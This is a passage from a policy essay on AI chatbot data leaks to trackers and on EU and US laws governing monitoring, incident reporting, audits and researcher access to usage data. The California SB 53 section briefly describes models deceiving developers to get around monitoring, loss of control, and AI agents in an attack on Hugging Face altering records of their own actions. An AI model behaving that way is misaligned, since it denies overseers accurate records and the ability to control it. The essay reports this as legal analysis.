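Much of this seems accidental. Trackers routinely record a web page's title, which on a news site is just a headline. Chat services create a title from the user's question, so the trackers pick up a summary of a private conversation. ChatGPT also sent titles, but it no longer had the trackers involved when the researchers ran a second experiment.

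Two other teams found similar leaks. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues report that the websites of six of nine services and three of eight Android apps disclosed conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots to third parties. Some services also left whole conversations open to anyone with the link. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 15 of 20 chatbots shared conversation links or identifiers with advertising, analytics or social media companies.

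These studies show that some companies protect conversations less carefully on their own websites than Anthropic's pilot did when sharing data with outside researchers. A company that lets a tracker collect its users' questions has a weak privacy argument for refusing to give a researcher a noisy count. But the leaks vary greatly between companies, and the tests recorded only what the sites sent, not what the trackers did with it. One leak also doesn't justify another, and the sensible response to a tracker that collects health questions is to remove it.

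The leaks could make research releases riskier. Anthropic's threat model assumes an attacker who has only what a member of the public could reasonably obtain. An advertising company that holds email addresses and conversation titles has much more. It could try to match them with the descriptions in a published dataset, and might identify people whom the public could not.

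## What does the law require?

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders access voluntarily, and either company could refuse next time. The law already requires some AI companies to monitor their systems and report serious incidents, but it seldom requires them to show researchers anything. The main exception is the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines. The Act will cover at least part of ChatGPT from January 2027.

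### Four duties

Monitoring a system, reporting incidents to an authority, submitting to an outside audit, and giving researchers data are four separate duties, though people often confuse them. A company could fulfil the first three without any researcher seeing a record.

| Law | Who must act | Monitor | Report incidents | Outside audit | Data for researchers | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
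| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the companies that put them on the market | Yes (Article 72) | Yes (Article 73) | Some systems | No | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Yes, as the code of practice sets out | Yes (Article 55) | The Commission may evaluate a model | No | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
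| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Yearly risk assessment | No general duty | Yearly | Yes (Article 40) | January 2027 for ChatGPT |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | No separate duty | Yes | No | No | January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No separate duty | Yearly count of crisis referrals | No | No | January 2026, with counts from July 2027 |
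| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No separate duty | Yes | No | No | January 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 doesn't cover near misses. The provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

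Both articles cover only high-risk systems. The Act defines these largely by their use in fields such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. The invented airline assistant would probably not count as high-risk, and neither would a general chatbot that someone talks to every evening.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have EU safety rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act. In practice, the later dates probably also govern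 Articles 72 and 73, because most of the rules on high-risk systems are in Chapter III. But those two articles are in Chapter IX, so a lawyer could argue that they already apply.

Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

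High-risk systems will also have to log events automatically, and companies will have to keep the logs for at least six months. Authorities can demand these logs, but researchers have no right to see them.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Under Article 55, developers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. If a European teenager died after conversations with a chatbot like Adam Raine's, Article 73 would not apply, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system, but Article 55 might. Even then, the developer would first have to accept that its model had contributed to the death, which OpenAI denies in the Raine case.

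A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with these rules. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Under Measure 3.5, signatories are asked to gather information after a model's release about what it can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. A signatory that runs its own product on the model must also monitor the model in that product. Suggested methods include user feedback, incident forms, logging that protects privacy, and joint research with academics, but signatories can use others. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor Measure 3.5 specifies how to analyse the data.

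Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply to models that are as safe as ones already assessed. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay findings by more than 30 business days.

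This resembles the safe harbour that researchers had asked for, but it gives evaluators access to the model, not to the records of its use. An evaluator could test how the model answers questions about stopping epilepsy medicine without learning how many patients had asked it about this.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, order a company to fix a problem and impose fines. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

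The Omnibus added a chapter on enforcement. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the AI Office can now also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day.

These powers come close to the regulator's tier in Strauss and colleagues' plan, because officials could use them to ask what a company's monitoring had found. But the experts would work for the Commission and have to keep the company's secrets. An academic who wanted to study loneliness could not apply to use the powers.

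### How researchers get data under Article 40

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, has its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(4) gives "vetted researchers" access to data that these companies do not publish. The procedure works like this:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the final decision.
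2. She shows that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and needs it for her study. She must also disclose her funding and promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a reasoned request with a deadline.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative.
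5. The regulator decides, and the company provides the data by a suitable route, which could be a secure room.

The study must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to minors, mental well-being or elections, or assess what the company has done about them. The researcher chooses the question within those limits, and the regulator decides who gets access. In Anthropic's pilot, by contrast, the company selected the three teams.

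Article 40(12) creates a second, simpler right that covers only data already publicly accessible on the service. Researchers at non-profit organisations can use it without the full vetting.

### Have platforms complied?

Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, used documents from January 2018 to December 2024 to check X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta against the requirements of Article 40. They judged that all four offered secure access to data but that none met the requirement for historical data. No platform gave researchers measures of how far its algorithms had spread particular posts, or access to posts that moderators had removed.

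The terms for researchers were also poor. X closed its academic programme in 2023 and sold researchers 10,000 posts for $100 a month or two million for $5,000. Reddit approved about 34% of applications and required researchers to let its staff review papers before publication. Yet all four companies gave commercial partners extensive access. Burnat and Davidson reasonably argue that this weakens the companies' claim to be protecting privacy.

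Burnat and Davidson's ratings of legal compliance are less reliable than these details. Reddit did not come under the strictest rules until August 2026, so it could not have broken Article 40 during the audit. The detailed EU rules needed for vetted access came into force only in October 2025, so the audit mostly examined programmes the companies had designed themselves. Burnat and Davidson also cite Article 40(12) as requiring researchers to publish their results free of charge. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) correctly describes it as the right to publicly accessible data.

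In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Vetted access has also begun to work for at least one AI product. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites.

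### Is ChatGPT covered?

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of its search function, more than three times the threshold. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* calls this the first such designation of an AI assistant. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include yearly independent audits and researcher access. It could face fines of up to 6% of its global turnover.

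It is unsettled whether the designation covers ordinary conversations. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but does not always do so. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate the two functions. They compare it to Snapchat's designation, which covered its social network but not its private messages. If the Commission treats ChatGPT the same way, researchers could study which news sites its search results cite, but perhaps not how it responds to lonely users in conversation.

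Two arguments support wider coverage. First, OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one of these. Second, the Commission will be able to examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, and it would be strange if officials could investigate the chat function but researchers could not study it. However, the Commission's power to inspect does not by itself extend the researchers' right.

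The simpler right in Article 40(12) will probably be of little use for this purpose, because almost all conversations with ChatGPT are private. The right is useful on a social network because millions of posts there are public.

The yearly audits are more thorough, since auditors can see all relevant data and visit the company's premises. But OpenAI will hire and pay the auditor, whose job is to check compliance with the Act. The public will get the auditor's report with confidential parts removed, and nobody else will be able to use the data to study other questions.

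### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 makes developers of frontier models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
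- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Incidents of the fourth kind can be reportable before anyone is hurt, which goes further than the EU's definition. But ordinary harms from chatbots are not covered. A suicide after months of conversations would not qualify, and neither would a hundred wrong answers about medicines, unless they amounted to a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably have been reportable only as the fourth kind, because the agents altered some records of their own actions. Lawyers could argue about whether those alterations were serious enough to qualify.

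New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version tied the definition to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least a billion dollars in damage. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires public disclosure of the reports.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, more directly addresses the harms that families have described in court. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the office will publish the data.

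These counts will be new public information about a serious risk, but they will be hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot made 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next. It might have had twice as many users in distress, or it might have recognised a larger share of them. The counts also omit conversations in which the chatbot should have referred someone but did not.

Federal law imposes no equivalent duty. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company could break it without violating the law.

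### How much falls outside these duties?

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide fall outside any framework for reporting incidents. They found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had AI-specific reporting duties. Their list does not include SB 243 or Illinois's SB 315. They based their conclusion on the laws' scope rather than a count of deployments, but it is very plausible, since two of the three laws cover only a handful of developers and the EU's covers only certain uses and models. The conclusion also leaves out general safety laws, which may require a manufacturer to report an accident with a medical device or a self-driving car whether or not AI caused it.

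Even within the EU, the reports will go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. Researchers could therefore be no better informed even when a company complies fully with Article 73.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure whether companies already do what such rules require. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, after removing deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases. They then used software to search the reports and the database's labels for signs that someone had met the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary framework from NIST.

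In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Among incidents serious enough for Article 73, 82.9% showed no sign of a report to an authority. Companies' internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% fully or partly met the AI Act standard, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders detected.

The 77.1% mostly reflects what journalists and others wrote, and a journalist covering a biased hiring tool may not mention whether the company was monitoring it. The figure does not mean that companies broke the law in three-quarters of cases. Article 72 didn't exist for the first part of the period, the high-risk rules will not apply in practice until December 2027, and the sample isn't limited to Europe.

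The method itself also produces part of the gap between 87.5% and 5.3%. The software treated how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so an incident that a company discovered itself was already likely to pass. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the 24 cases are few and may come from unusually well-run organisations, but they do not mention this circularity. The data cannot support their projection from these cases that better monitoring could raise compliance with the AI Act from below 10% to above 85%.

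Another headline figure, that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment, has a similar weakness. That percentage matches 478 of all 480 incidents, but the GDPR applied to only 219. The assessment is also not among the nine provisions the paper lists as coded. Mumtaz and colleagues have left comparing the software's labels with experts' judgements to future work.

The study does show how little outsiders can learn about companies' monitoring from the public record. For 92.2% of the incidents under the GDPR, the software could not determine whether the company had complied. Someone with the companies' own records could determine this in many of these cases.

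### Stanford's case for reporting

Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) proposes that governments build a broader reporting system. Developers and other companies that use their models would file structured reports of failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour, as people in other industries already do for harms and malfunctions. The paper's argument starts from the limits of testing before release.

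The brief uses social media as a warning. Governments didn't require platforms to monitor or report harms systematically, so officials knew little about the effects on mental health until there was a crisis. The brief also argues that reporting could prevent unnecessary regulation by showing lawmakers where the real gaps are. It says a government could start small and expand the system over time without a large new agency.

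This is a good case for collecting more reports, especially of harms that fall below the thresholds in SB 53 and Article 73. The reports would be less useful for finding out how common those harms are because, like press coverage, they would lack usage figures and miss any harm that nobody recognised.

### What the nearest right would need

As of December 2026, no law gives researchers a general right to the usage records of AI systems. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act comes closest. It already applies to AI features inside designated search engines, and from January 2027 researchers will be able to request data about at least ChatGPT's search function.

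Before the right could support a study of emotional reliance, the Commission or a court would have to confirm that it covers ordinary conversations. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which supervises ChatGPT together with the Commission, would then have to agree that the study needs data from private chats and decide what form the data should take. OpenAI could object that the records contain confidential information. In response, the regulator could approve a query that returns only counts, or let researchers check a few hundred conversations in a secure room, instead of giving them a copy of the logs.

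Even a generous decision would not open the records of other chatbots, and a companion app with five million devoted users in the EU would fall far below the threshold of 45 million. Lawmakers could fix this by basing the right on the kind of risk as well as the number of users, or by adding a research right to the AI Act. A quicker option would be to extend Measure 3.5 to give outside evaluators summary usage data as well as model access, but this would bind only the companies that chose to sign.
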